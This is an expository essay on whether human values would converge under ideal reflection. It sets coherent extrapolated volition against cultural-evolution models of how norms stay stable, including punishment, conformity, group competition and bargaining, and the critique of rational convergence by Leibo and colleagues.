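# Cultural evolution and the idea that human values would converge under ideal reflection

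## Ideal agreement and cultural evolution explained

Idealization means working out what people would value under better conditions, such as having more knowledge, more time to think, or more contact with one another. Some proposals for aligning advanced AI with human interests rest on it. The designers would have the AI work out what people would want after such improvement and act on the wishes that agree, instead of writing a moral code into it. Cultural evolution, which belongs to a different literature in anthropology, biology and psychology, is change over time in what a population believes, values and does. It happens because people learn some ideas and practices, and pass them on, more than others. Researchers in this field explain many moral rules as inherited answers to problems a group once faced, such as who may water cattle at which well, or whose animals it is wrong to steal.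 Together, the two literatures raise the question of what people's idealized selves would agree on if their morals are inherited answers to local problems.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

One AI proposal of this kind is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). Eliezer Yudkowsky set it out in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) while working at the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He starts by distinguishing what a person decides from what the person wants in a fuller sense, which he calls the person's volition.

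Suppose Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. A friend who knows this and hands him box A has done what he asked but has not helped him. Fred's decision is for box A, but his volition is for box B, since he wanted A only because he thought it held the diamond.

Extrapolation is the step from the actual Fred to a Fred who knows where the diamond is. That step is so short that it is easy to miss. Yudkowsky then lengthens it by making Fred a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence, and asks what this Fred would want the code of a benevolent AI to look like. To answer, Fred would need years of education and would have to settle moral questions he does not yet know how to ask. Yudkowsky adds that Freds who lived through different histories along the way would probably write different AIs. This is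 path dependence, in which the outcome depends on the starting point and the order of events as well as on present conditions, and here it arises even for a single person.

Yudkowsky describes coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), in what he calls poetic terms, as what humankind would wish if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and "had grown up farther together". CEV includes only the extrapolated wishes that converge and support one another. People's own wishes also govern how their volition is extrapolated. For example, if Fred would not want a desire included in his volition, the extrapolation leaves it out.

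The diamond case illustrates "knew more". For "thought faster", Fred plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but would see a simpler way after another week's thought. Yudkowsky also uses the phrase to mean thinking better, not only longer. For "were more the people we wished we were", he imagines that Fred has decided to kill a man called Steve. Fred says that Steve hurts people and must be stopped, but this is a rationalization of his hatred for Steve. Fred also believes that hatred is never a reason to kill, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If his hatred shrank as he wishes, the thought of the murder would horrify him, so Yudkowsky leaves the murder out of Fred's volition. "Grown up farther together" rules out extrapolating the person that someone would become alone in a padded cell. People change by living with other people, and the extrapolation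 has to include that change and the social pressures that make people kinder.

These conditions have quite different effects. In Yudkowsky's examples, more knowledge and better thinking help Fred choose better means to the same ends, and he still wants the diamond and the banana. The wish to be a better person changes his ends, by a standard he already holds. Growing up together changes them through other people. A theory of culture bears on CEV most directly here, because a model of people growing up together is a model of how they learn values from each other.

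Yudkowsky offers three measures, which he admits are ad hoc, of how far an extrapolation can be trusted. *Spread* is unpredictability. Fred may have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, and nothing knowable today may settle whether he will. Uncertainty about what sort of person to become can make many later decisions unpredictable too. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when Fred would refuse a banana if he got one and complain if he did not. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the person's present self, and how shaky the steps that led to it are. At short distance, Fred would readily agree once someone explained. At medium distance, he would need long education and argument before the conclusion looked obvious. At long distance, he would find his own extrapolated wish incomprehensible.

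All three apply to one person at a time. For humankind the corresponding term is *coherence*: strong agreement among many people's extrapolated volitions, with little spread or muddle on the point in question and no strong opposition. Coherence differs from a majority. A weak and muddled preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10%. (What the AI should do where wishes fail to cohere is a matter of the proposal's safeguards.)

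### Agreement, correctness and common starting points

Yudkowsky gives reasons to expect coherence. Many disagreements rest on different guesses about matters of fact, and knowledge would remove them. Others come from poor thinking, from impulses people would rather not have, or from choices they would not want counted. He also argues that when groups hate one another, as Israelis and Palestinians or Catholics and Protestants in Belfast may, their hatreds cancel out, while the wishes of people who loved everyone, such as Gandhi and Martin Luther King, add up.

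How much this establishes depends on how many moral disagreements have one of those sources. Two peoples might know the same facts, reason equally well and approve of their own values on reflection, and still differ over whether a stranger has the same claim on them as a cousin. The argument from love does not settle such disagreements either, because two clans can each want the good pasture for themselves without hating each other. Yudkowsky does not claim to know that coherence will appear, and he allows that there may be nothing that humanity, in his sense, can be said to want.

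Discussions of the subject often treat three separate claims as one. One is that idealized people would agree, and another is that what they agreed on would be correct. Agreement doesn't guarantee correctness, because a bias common to the whole species could survive any amount of reflection. Someone who believes in moral truths can also believe that some careful, well-informed people would miss them. Yudkowsky hopes for a good deal of agreement but is wary of claiming correctness. He calls it "quite unlikely" that some grand unifying moral theory, the same for everyone, is waiting to be found. If humankind's CEV did something he disagreed with, he would feel no obligation to change his mind, since a CEV "has no moral authority". When he uses the phrase "the right answer", he means the answer he would give if he knew more, thought faster and had grown up farther with everyone else, which is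 a claim about what he is asking when he asks a moral question.

The remaining claim is that idealized people might agree only because they started in much the same place. Strictly, convergence means arriving at the same values from different starting points, so the word fits badly when everyone began with the same emotions and upbringing. Agreement is also weaker evidence of truth when it comes from a shared starting point, just as matching testimony is weaker evidence when the witnesses could have talked beforehand. The source of the agreement matters less to CEV, which concerns the human beings now alive and can make use of whatever they have in common. Yudkowsky thinks they have a great deal in common, and he describes a shared emotional psychology as an invisible background assumption of human dealings.

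He also sees that starting points can matter in the design itself. Programmers must choose an initial definition of volition, and he allows that different reasonable choices might lead to different stable results, each best by its own standard, or to essentially the same one. He would not mind if there were several, so long as the result was a good place to live. But a philosopher who wanted the right outcome would need a *privileged endpoint*, meaning a set of values that idealization would reach from any reasonable starting point, or that has a better claim than its rivals to be right. Cultural evolution bears on whether such an endpoint exists because it offers an account of how people acquired their starting points.

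### Two kinds of inheritance

The main theory of cultural evolution is dual-inheritance theory, which holds that people inherit traits through both genes and culture, and that each kind of inheritance shapes the other. Researchers began to build mathematical models of it in the mid-1970s. *The Origins and Psychology of Human Cooperation* (Henrich and Muthukrishna, 2021) compares the two kinds of inheritance. A child combines the genes of two parents, with few copying errors, and natural selection on the result is weak. A learner can take ideas from many people and copies them less exactly. Selection among ideas is also strong, because people notice, remember and repeat some far more than others. Culture can therefore change much faster than genes.

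Humans depend on this second inheritance more than any other animal does. Henrich and Muthukrishna point to European explorers stranded in the Arctic, Panama or Australia. Despite their large brains, they could not work out how to find water, make suitable clothing or remove the poison from plants, all of which foragers learn from their elders. *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* (2025) describes the general view that culture entails learning from others, usually mixed with trial and error.

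Children and adults are selective about whom they copy, attending more to people who seem skilled, successful or prestigious, and to those who resemble them in sex or ethnicity. They rely more on others when a problem is hard or the situation uncertain. Many theorists also propose a conformist tendency, a disposition to copy the most common behaviour more often than expected from its frequency alone. *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* (2012) argues that if learners only ever followed the majority, a small improvement in the shape of an arrowhead would never spread, however useful it was. But copying successful people lets the better arrowhead spread, so the design improves over generations without any one maker planning it.

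People also learn values in this way. Henrich and Muthukrishna cite experiments in which other people's choices changed what participants liked, how much they gave to charity, how patient they were and whether they would pay to punish a stranger's misconduct. The moral part of culture consists largely of norms. Chudek and Henrich (2011), in *Culture–gene coevolution, norm-psychology and the emergence of human prosociality*, define these as learned standards of behaviour that a community shares and enforces, and they argue that humans evolved a psychology for dealing with them. People identify the local rules, remember and adopt them, and notice and condemn those who break them. They feel shame at the thought of breaking a rule, guilt after breaking one, and pride in upholding it. A newcomer therefore learns both how to act and how to judge those who act otherwise. Once most people in a group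 have learned both, deviating leaves a person worse off, and the norm can last for generations whether or not it benefits anyone. How many different norms can persist in this way is a question for formal models.

House and colleagues observed some of this learning in an experiment that Henrich and Muthukrishna describe. The participants were 833 children and 255 adults from eight populations, ranging from Hadza hunter-gatherers in Tanzania to city dwellers in Berlin. Each chose between taking two rewards and leaving an anonymous partner none, or taking one and giving the partner one. Beforehand they watched a video in which an adult from their own community called the equal split good and the selfish one bad, or the reverse, or said that both were fine. Adults chose the equal split more often in places where more people judged it correct. Older children were closer than younger ones to the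 behaviour and judgments of the adults around them, so children's choices changed with age in different ways across the eight populations. Yet in every population the video moved children's choices towards what the speaker recommended. A single choice about dividing rewards captures only a small part of anyone's morality. Still, the pattern fits the theory, because children in all eight populations were ready to take up a norm and took up the local one.

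That combination explains how neighbouring groups can differ in culture when they hardly differ in genes. People marry and move between groups, and the resulting mixing of genes steadily reduces genetic differences. Migrants often adopt the practices of the place where they settle, so cultural differences can persist despite this movement. Researchers measure both kinds of difference with a statistic called F<sub>ST</sub>, the share of all the variation in a set of traits that lies between groups rather than within them. A value of 0 means that two groups have the same mix of traits, and 1 means that knowing a person's group would tell you all their traits. Bell, Richerson and McElreath (2009) compared neighbouring groups on both kinds of difference in *Culture rather than genes provides greater scope for the evolution of large-scale human prosociality*, and concluded that selection between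 large groups is more plausible for cultural variation than for genetic variation.

Handley and Mathew (2020), in *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*, measured cultural differences among four herding peoples of northern Kenya, the Turkana, Samburu, Rendille and Borana. They asked 759 people about 49 norms of pastoral life, such as those on raiding, punishment and the family. Between pairs of these peoples, the cultural F<sub>ST</sub> ranged from 0.087 to 0.215, meaning that up to about a fifth of the variation lay between groups. For genes, they cite a study of 27 adjacent ethnic groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where the largest value was 0.002. A closer test would measure both in the same people, but a gap of forty times or more leaves a lot of room for error from comparing different populations. Cultural differences were much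 smaller between clans, and between territorial sections of the Turkana, where the values ranged from 0.002 to 0.058. Even between the two most different peoples, most of the variation lay within each people, so speaking of "the values" of a culture can mislead.

Some of these differences may be local adaptations, norms that spread or persisted because they worked in a group's particular conditions. But conditions do not explain all of them. Chudek and Henrich report that among groups with the same surroundings and technology, some cooperate only in warfare and fishing, and others only in house-building and ritual.

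Not everyone accepts that copying has such a large influence. Smith (2020), in *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, reviewed the evidence and found little support for widespread conformism, especially where cooperation is at stake. In economic games where players could learn from one another, they tended to copy high earners, who were the most selfish, so cooperation often fell. People also change their ideas of a fair division according to how much luck affects the harvest or the hunt, how scarce resources are and whether there is war, and they can do this without copying anyone. Differences between societies would look much the same whether people copied one another or responded to their circumstances independently. Smith also notes that people do not always live by the norms they state. Mukogodo parents express a preference for sons, which they probably borrowed from higher-status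 neighbours, but invest more in their daughters. Anyone trying to extrapolate their volition would first have to decide whether to start from what they say or what they do.

The dispute affects whether we should expect values to converge under ideal reflection. If two peoples differ over sharing because each is responding sensibly to its own circumstances, they may already hold the same conditional rule, such as sharing more when the catch depends on luck, and could recognize this by learning more about each other's circumstances. If they differ because each absorbed its norms in childhood and learned to condemn the alternative, knowing more may not remove the difference, and growing up together may only determine whose norms spread. Both processes probably shape most norms.

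Three positions start from this material. The first is that idealization has no privileged endpoint, because people who begin with different inherited norms would reach different values however well they reasoned. The second is that cultural evolution tends towards cooperation and eventually towards impartial norms, which give outsiders' interests the same weight as those of one's own group. On this view, idealized people would converge on values that societies are already moving towards. The third is that the demands of living together rule out many moralities but leave several that reflective people could accept.

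## How many different norms can be stable

Suppose two villages fish the same lake with the same boats and nets. In one, everyone who went out that day takes an equal share of the catch, while in the other the boat's owner takes a larger share and the crew divide the rest. Each village has kept its custom for generations. The lake can't explain the difference, so an explanation has to show how either custom can last once most people follow it, even though some villagers would do better on a given day by breaking it. If both customs can last, many others might too, and people who grew up under different ones would begin ideal reflection from different starting points.

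Game theorists call a pattern of behaviour an equilibrium if nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour. Many situations have *multiple equilibria*, meaning several patterns that are each stable once most people follow them. *Social Norms* (Young, 2007) gives a simple example in which two people each demand a share of a dollar. They get their shares if the demands add up to a dollar or less, and otherwise they get nothing. If one demands 43 cents and the other 57, neither can gain by changing only their own demand. The same is true of 50 and 50, or of 10 and 90. Equal division counts as a norm because people customarily divide money that way and everyone knows it, though other divisions would be just as stable.

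Henrich (2021) remarks in *Game Theory in Cultural Evolution* that economists often treat having so many equilibria as a nuisance. Researchers on cultural evolution instead use it to explain much of the variation between societies, which they think arose because groups that learn separately settle into different equilibria.

### How punishment holds a norm in place

Dividing a dollar needs no enforcement, because a person who demands too much gets nothing. But when people share a catch, a fisher who hides some of his fish keeps them and still receives a share of everyone else's. His neighbours can remove this advantage by punishing him, perhaps by refusing to help mend his nets.

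Boyd and Richerson (1992), in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, modelled punishment of this kind and found that it can stabilize cooperation in a large group, and other costly behaviour just as well.

The payoffs that Boyd, Gintis and colleagues (2003), in *The evolution of altruistic punishment*, used in a later model make the reasoning easy to follow. Call the cost of complying with the norm c. Let p be the penalty that a norm-breaker would suffer if everyone in the group punished, and let y be the share of the group that does punish, so that the breaker loses py. Every villager also gets some benefit, B, from living where the norm prevails. The payoffs are then:

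- B − c for a villager who complies
- B − py for a villager who breaks the norm

Complying is the better choice when py > c. With c = 0.2 and p = 0.8, the two sides are equal when y is 0.25, so compliance is better for everybody once punishers make up more than a quarter of the group. In a village of 100 people, that takes at least 26 punishers.

B does not appear in the condition because a villager receives it whether or not he complies. (His own compliance adds slightly to B, but in a large group his share of that addition is tiny.) The size of the benefit therefore makes no difference to whether the norm is stable. Suppose a village requires everyone to throw a fifth of the catch back into the lake. The rule benefits nobody, but if 30 of 100 villagers punish those who ignore it, a villager who breaks it saves 0.2 and loses 0.24 in punishment. So everyone keeps throwing fish away, though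 they would all be better off without the rule. The same arithmetic applies to a crew member who hands extra fish to the boat's owner.

Henrich thinks such mechanisms may explain harmful customs, including foot binding, female genital cutting, and funeral rites in which mourners ate the brains of dead relatives and so spread a fatal disease. *The Evolution of Social Norms* (Young 2015) lists duelling and blood feuds among the practices that social pressure has sustained. The condition shows only that a harmful norm can last, and a particular norm may also have lasted for other reasons. Young notes that foot binding also improved a daughter's chances of marriage and displayed her family's status.

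When too few people punish rule-breakers, individuals do better by breaking the rule, and people stop following it. Boyd and Richerson found that wherever punishment could sustain full cooperation, a state with no cooperation and no punishment was also stable. Each possible rule therefore has at least two stable states, one in which people enforce it and one in which they ignore it. With ten independent rules, a village could settle into any of 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, combinations.

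### Why anyone punishes

The condition takes the share of punishers as given, but punishing also lowers the punisher's payoff. *Model 11*, Alex Mesoudi's teaching version of the 2003 model, gives an example of a group of four in which everyone starts with a payoff of 1. One person breaks the norm, one complies but never punishes, and two comply and punish. Each punisher lowers the norm breaker's payoff by 0.2, leaving 0.6. The person who only complies loses 0.2 by complying and ends with 0.8. Each punisher loses the same 0.2 plus 0.05 for punishing, and ends with 0.75. The norm breaker does worst, but the person who leaves the punishing to others does better than the punishers. If people copy those who earn more, punishers become rarer until the norm collapses.

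Boyd and Richerson solved this problem by having punishers also punish anyone who fails to punish. That raises the same question of why anyone would enforce this further duty, and so on without end. In *Why People Punish Defectors*, Henrich and Boyd (2001) granted that the endless series is logically sound but thought it "seems like a mathematical trick". They proposed that a slight tendency to conform would be enough to keep punishment stable.

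In their model people copy those who earn more, and they also copy whatever is most common. If x is the share of people with some trait, one round of learning changes x by

x(1 − x) × [(1 − a)D + a(2x − 1)]

D is the trait's payoff advantage over its rival, scaled between −1 and 1, and a is the strength of conformity, between 0 and 1. The conformist term is positive when more than half the group has the trait and negative when less than half does.

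If nearly everyone shares the catch but nobody punishes, sharing has the greatest possible disadvantage, D = −1, and conformity can keep it common only if a is above 0.5. Henrich and Boyd reject a value that high because useful new practices could then never spread. If nearly everyone also punishes, the only people left to punish are those who failed to share by mistake, so a person who never punishes saves very little. The conformity needed to keep punishment common is roughly the rate of mistakes multiplied by the cost of punishing and divided by the cost of being punished. If people make mistakes 2% of the time and punishing costs a quarter as much as being punished, a has to exceed only about 0.005, a hundredth of the value needed without punishment.

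Even weaker conformity can sustain the duty to punish people who fail to punish, because the occasions for it are rarer. However weak the tendency to conform, it stabilizes punishment at some level. This makes punishing advantageous at the level below, and so on down until sharing itself is advantageous.

This argument needs some conformity in matters of cooperation, for which Smith's review found little support. Henrich and Boyd acknowledge that many of the experiments they cite used easy perceptual judgments and did not separate people who thought the majority was probably right from people who went along to avoid looking odd. They reply that conformity evolved as a shortcut for problems of every kind, and that people cannot easily tell a cooperative problem from the others. The claim that people cannot easily tell is doubtful in some cases, since a fisher dividing his catch surely knows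 that he is giving fish away.

In other models, punishing benefits the punisher. Henrich describes one by Bhui and colleagues that draws on observations of village life in the South Pacific. A villager who fails to contribute to a common task gets a bad reputation, and others may then steal from him without damaging their own reputations. Because the thieves gain, nobody has to sacrifice anything to enforce the norm.

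Evidence from outside the laboratory also suggests that enforcing norms usually places little burden on the enforcers. Guala (2010), in *Reciprocity*, accepted that costly punishment raises cooperation in experiments, but found that neither ethnography nor the history of commonly owned resources supported the idea that people without central authority rely on it. Their institutions tend to keep the burden of imposing sanctions low. Baum and Richerson (2025), in *Cultural evolution in the laboratory*, showed that groups can learn to coordinate punishment. Groups of ten students played for ten rounds, and each group passed on written advice or returning members to the next. The effect of punishment depended on how many students chose to punish, and later groups coordinated it better. But the students were enforcing contributions to a common fund, a kind of norm that benefits the group.

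Guala's criticism bears more on how communities enforce norms than on how many norms they can enforce. Villagers can shun a man for hiding fish or for refusing to throw fish back, and a bad reputation harms him either way.

### Competition between groups

If punishment or reputation can keep either fishing custom stable, something else must explain why some stable norms become common and others disappear. One candidate is *cultural group selection*, in which norms spread because the groups that hold them grow, win conflicts, attract migrants or are imitated. When a village loses a fight, its members may survive, join the winners and take up their customs. Neighbouring groups differ far more in culture than in genes, so this kind of selection can affect culture more strongly.

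Boyd and colleagues simulated 128 groups. One contained only punishers, who cooperated and penalized anyone who did not. The other 127 contained only people who never cooperated. Each period of the simulation had several steps:

1. People cooperated or not, with occasional mistakes, and punishers penalized those who did not.
2. Each person met another, usually from the same group but one time in a hundred from a different one, and copied that person with a probability that rose with the other's payoff. Someone with 0.8 who met someone with 1 copied them with probability 1/1.8, or about 0.56.
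3. The groups formed pairs, and each pair fought with probability 0.015, a rate taken from estimates for small-scale societies. A group's chance of winning was one half plus half the difference between the other group's share of non-cooperators and its own. A group with 20% non-cooperators therefore beat a group with 60% seven times in ten. The losing group became a copy of the winning one.
4. A few people switched behaviour at random.

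Each group fought about once every 67 periods, so a cooperative group had to keep its norm for a long time between fights. A group that cooperated without punishing was at risk whenever a few non-cooperators appeared, because they earned more and others copied them. In a group of punishers, non-cooperators earned less than everyone else. Punishers still earned less than people who cooperated without punishing, but this gap nearly disappeared when there was hardly anyone to punish, and occasional fights were enough to make up for it. Boyd and colleagues found that competition between groups kept cooperation common only in small groups unless people punished non-cooperators, which allowed it to last in considerably larger ones.

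In this simulation a group's chance of winning depends only on how many of its members cooperate. Two fishing villages that both kept their customs faithfully would be evenly matched, and competition would favour one only if its custom made it stronger. Paying owners more might lead people to build more boats, while equal shares might attract crews from elsewhere. Henrich cites a model he built with Boyd of stratified societies, where one class regularly gets the better side of its dealings with another. The unequal arrangement can be stable, but competition between societies tends to favour an equal division of what the two classes produce together. Even so, a lake where boats are scarce might favour the owners' custom. A norm that helps a group succeed against other groups also need not be fair to them, which bears on the claim that cultural evolution leads to impartial norms.

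Some researchers doubt that group selection is needed to explain cooperation. Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2015), in *Group Cooperation without Group Selection*, changed some standard assumptions. Punishers could penalize only some offences, people who had been punished could cooperate later to avoid more punishment, and each person belonged to several overlapping groups. Punishment then spread because it gave individuals an advantage, even in sizable groups.

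The simulation by Boyd and colleagues also makes assumptions that favor group selection. It begins with one group made up entirely of punishers, which *Model 11* attributes to chance or individual learning. It also assumes that cooperative groups win more fights and that losing groups copy the winners completely. More mixing between groups would weaken the effect, because groups that learn from each other become more alike, leaving fewer differences for competition to select between. These doubts matter particularly for harmful norms, because punishment can protect them within a group, and they are less likely to be removed if competition between groups is weak.

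### Mistakes and the long run

Norms can also change without a contest between groups. People make mistakes, experiment and act on whims. A norm usually survives this, but if enough people deviate at once, deviating becomes the better choice for the rest and the whole group switches. *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) shows that if such deviations keep occurring, the number of equilibria likely to prevail in the long run falls drastically.

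The stag hunt is a standard example in game theory of a game with more than one equilibrium. Two hunters who go after a stag together get 4 each, but a hunter who goes after a stag alone gets 0. Hunting hare brings 3, whatever the other hunter does. Everyone hunting stag is an equilibrium, and so is everyone hunting hare, but everyone is better off hunting stag. A hunter who thinks his partner will choose stag with probability q expects 4q from choosing it too, so he prefers stag only if q is more than three-quarters.

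Suppose a village has 20 hunters who each choose between stag and hare. Each assumes that a partner will behave as the village did last season and picks the better response, but one time in ten does the opposite by mistake. If everyone has been hunting stag, six mistakes in one season cut the share of stag hunters to 70%, and everyone turns to hare the next season. That many mistakes occur about once in 90 seasons. If everyone has been hunting hare, a return to stag takes 16 mistakes in one season, which occur about once in three trillion seasons. The village therefore spends almost all its time hunting hare.

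Game theorists call hare the *risk-dominant* choice because it has the higher expected payoff, 3 against 2 for stag, for a hunter who thinks the partner equally likely to choose either. Young gives a rule for games of this form, using the example of kinds of money that people can also wear as jewellery. Each option's score is the payoff that depends on others making the same choice plus twice the payoff that does not, and the option with the higher score prevails in the long run. Stag scores 4 and hare scores 6, so hare prevails. When every payoff depends on others making the same choice, the rule picks the option that is best for everyone.

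*Coalitional stochastic stability* notes two limits to this kind of prediction. Ellison found that the wait for enough mistakes can be extremely long, although it is shorter where a society can change by small steps. Bergin and Lipman proved that any stable state can be the long-run one, given suitable error rates. In the village of 20, suppose hare hunters still make mistakes one time in ten but stag hunters only one time in a thousand. The village then abandons stag less often than hare, so it spends most of its time hunting stag. Predicting the long run therefore requires knowing how often people deviate under each norm. Even then, either switch in this example would take trillions of seasons.

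Some norms have stayed stable for a long time and then changed suddenly. Young points out that foot binding lasted for centuries in China and then almost disappeared within a generation. People may have stayed in this bad equilibrium because nobody could leave it on their own. Stag hunters who are stuck hunting hare could escape by talking, since they all prefer the stag and need only be sure of one another. Young's models exclude this kind of escape by assuming that people know only part of what is happening around them, respond to the recent past and do not plan to change the whole pattern. Coherent extrapolated volition would remove many of these limits by giving people more knowledge and more time together. Inferior norms of this type are therefore weak evidence that idealized people would disagree.

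### Bargains between owners and crews

In the fishing villages, talking may not be enough, because owners and crews want different things. Young analyses this sort of bargain between two groups. Suppose an owner and a crew member can choose among three contracts, which give them 5 and 1, 3 and 3, or 1 and 5 respectively. If they insist on different contracts, they get nothing. All three contracts are equilibria, and each gives a total of 6.

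Random deviations can move the village to equal terms more easily than away from them. Under the contract that favours owners, crews have little to lose. Suppose a quarter of owners offer equal terms. A crew member who insists on equal terms gets 3 a quarter of the time, averaging 0.75. One who accepts the old terms gets 1 three-quarters of the time, also averaging 0.75. If any more owners deviate, crews do better by insisting on equal terms, and the owners then have to follow. Equal terms are harder to dislodge because either side would be giving up 3. One side does better to switch only if more than three-eighths of the other side deviate in its favour.

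Young (1998), in *Conventional Contracts*, found the same tendency more generally. Over the long run, this kind of learning tends to lead to efficient contracts that give both sides payoffs near the middle of the possible range. *Conventional contracts, intentional behavior and logit choice* describes an experiment that tested which of four theoretical divisions was most likely to be the long-run custom. The participants did not know what their partners stood to gain, so a wish to be fair could not affect their choices. The equal division came out as the most likely, although the experiment was too short to observe the long run.

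The long-run division depends on how people deviate from custom. It can be different if they deviate on purpose and only in their own favour, as some models assume. An unequal custom may even persist because the poor are numerous, since many of them would have to deviate at once to make up the same share of their class as a few members of a small elite. Customs can also be slow to respond to circumstances. Young reports that in late twentieth-century Illinois, more than half of farm contracts fixed the shares of landlord and tenant, and over 90% of those gave the landlord a half, two-fifths or a third.

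Even a norm of equality leaves room for several customs. In experiments that Young describes, two players divided a pile of chips and got nothing if they failed to agree. They usually split the chips equally when each chip was worth the same to both. When the chips were worth more money to one player than to the other, players could favour either equal chips or equal money, and they failed to agree much more often. The fishing villages face a similar choice, because an owner who pays for repairs could take a larger share of the fish and end the year no richer than the crew.

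Long-run tendencies may also be a poor guide to any one village at a given time. Acemoglu and Jackson (2015), in *History, Expectations, and Leadership in the Evolution of Social Norms*, modelled generations that have to coordinate with the ones before and after them. When people look mainly to the past, history alone determines whether their society has a norm of high or low cooperation. Societies that are otherwise the same can therefore have different norms, which is a form of path dependence.

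These calculations treat payoffs as fixed, but people also learn what to want and feel guilty when they break norms they have adopted. With guilt worth g added to the punishment condition, people do better by complying when py + g > c. With the earlier figures, guilt worth 0.1 cuts the necessary share of punishers from a quarter to an eighth, and guilt worth more than 0.2 makes punishers unnecessary. A crew member who has come to think that owners deserve more may not regard the extra fish as a loss. Young observes that norms established by chance can come to seem right and necessary if they last long enough.

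## The case against a privileged endpoint

A crew member who has come to believe that boat owners deserve more of the fish will take that belief with him into ideal reflection. He may drop it there. But he has to judge it by some standard, and he learned his standards in the same village. The case against a privileged endpoint extends this thought to whole peoples:

1. People get their moral outlooks from norms that spread as local adaptations or through the accidents of a group's history.
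2. Idealization starts from those outlooks, since it works out what these particular people would want under better conditions.
3. People also inherit the standards by which they idealize, such as what counts as a good reason, which changes in a person are improvements, and when a question is settled.
4. Peoples with different inheritances therefore need not arrive at the same values, even if none of them makes a mistake.
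5. No standard independent of all these inheritances ranks one arrival above another.
6. So idealization has no privileged endpoint.

Step 4 is only the claim that they need not agree, which is weaker than the claim that they will not. Step 5 is a philosophical claim that anthropology alone could not establish.

Different starting points are not enough to get to step 4. Let a number between 0 and 1 stand for the weight a person gives a stranger's interests, where 1 is the weight they give a cousin's. If one group starts at 0.2 and another at 0.9, and each round of reflection moves both halfway towards 0.5, the gap between them shrinks from 0.7 to 0.35, then to 0.175, and soon almost disappears.

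The gap can last if the two peoples reflect by different rules, so that one moves towards 0.3 and the other towards 0.8. It can also last if they share a rule that has several resting points. Suppose people resolve conflicts among their judgments in favour of the side that is already stronger, so that each round replaces x with 3x² − 2x³. Someone who starts at 0.4 goes to 0.35, then to 0.28, and reaches about 0.002 after six rounds. Someone who starts at 0.6 reaches 0.998, so two people who reason the same way from similar starting points end up at opposite extremes. Step 3 supplies the case of different rules, and path dependence supplies the case of a shared rule. The arithmetic doesn't show which rule human reflection resembles.

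### The Axiom of Rational Convergence

In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) argue against the assumption that reflection closes such gaps. They call it the Axiom of Rational Convergence, which holds that rational agents with enough time, information and reasoning ability, and free from bias and coercion, will reach a single correct set of beliefs, values or plans. They think much work on AI alignment rests on this assumption, and CEV is one of their main examples.

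Leibo and colleagues call rational convergence an axiom by analogy with geometry. Mathematicians who replaced Euclid's assumption about parallel lines got other consistent geometries, such as the geometry of a sphere. Leibo and colleagues suspect that a theory of AI safety could drop rational convergence in the same way. The analogy shows at most that the assumption is optional. Whether reflective people would agree is still a question of fact, as is which geometry fits the earth. Leibo and colleagues accept this and want the question studied empirically. As they read the evidence, some disagreements persist even when people have more education, information, time to think and freedom from domination. That counts against the axiom, but the people in such studies have only somewhat more of these things than their neighbours, while CEV concerns hypothetical people with vastly more.

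Leibo and colleagues find a further reason for doubt in cultural evolution. People rely on many practices without knowing why they work, which researchers call causal opacity. Leibo and colleagues argue that if this is true of a forager's techniques, it is surely true of the norms of large modern societies. Breaking a silly rule draws the same disapproval as breaking an important one, so members of a culture have trouble telling the two kinds of rule apart. They also cannot use their own culture's vocabulary to tell which of their principles other peoples would accept. Leibo and colleagues conclude that culture changes at least partly by means other than reasoned conversation.

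This is good evidence about how people came by their norms, but idealization would remove much of the opacity. Suppose a village forbids whistling on boats and forbids fishing in one bay each spring, and nobody remembers that fish spawn there. Villagers who knew more would see that only the fishing rule protects the catch. Opacity is more dangerous if the idealization is only partial, because villagers who can find no reason for closing the bay may drop the rule before they learn what it was for.

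Leibo and colleagues' account of standards of reasoning also supports step 3. One community accepts a claim after repeated tests, while another accepts it because a sacred text contains it, because elders vouch for it or because everyone agreed after long discussion. They regard these standards as norms that vary between cultures like any others, on questions of fact as well as value. If so, two peoples could each reflect faultlessly by their own standards and still diverge.

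The claim is more convincing about values than about facts. A village that tests its ideas about where the fish are will probably catch more than one that consults a text, and each village can see how much the other catches. But the size of a catch can't show who deserves the fish. Leibo and colleagues allow that better information and discussion could settle some disagreements, which they contrast with those that come from incompatible value systems. Step 3 therefore matters most where nothing outside the discussion can correct a mistake.

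Leibo and colleagues replace convergence with an image from the American philosopher Richard Rorty, who compared moral progress to sewing "a very large, elaborate, polychrome quilt" and contrasted this with getting a clearer view of something true and deep. The patches are communities with lasting differences, and courts, legislatures, conventions and habits of compromise stitch them together. On this view, people make moral order rather than discover it. Leibo and colleagues are right that societies have often held together without settling their disagreements, but we can't infer from this what their members would think after ideal reflection.

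They also take CEV to assume that idealized wishes are a truer or more correct version of human values. Yudkowsky claimed no moral authority for CEV, though it does require people's idealized wishes to agree on a good deal. The objection from lasting disagreement therefore applies to his proposal, but much of the criticism of a search for objective truth does not.

### Values and ways of getting energy

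In *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*, the historian Ian Morris (2015) argues that the three main ways societies have got their energy, foraging, farming and burning fossil fuels, each favour different values. Foragers tend to resist anyone who tries to dominate them or grow rich, but they accept a good deal of violence. Farming societies came to accept kings, forced labour and the rule of men over women. Industrial societies reject all three, though they tolerate more inequality of wealth than foragers do. Ranalli (2016), in *Fueling Value Change*, summarizes the pattern as tolerance of violence falling as people capture more energy, while tolerance of hierarchy rises with farming and then declines. Rough estimates put the chance of dying by violence at 10% among foragers, 5% in farming societies and 0.7% today.

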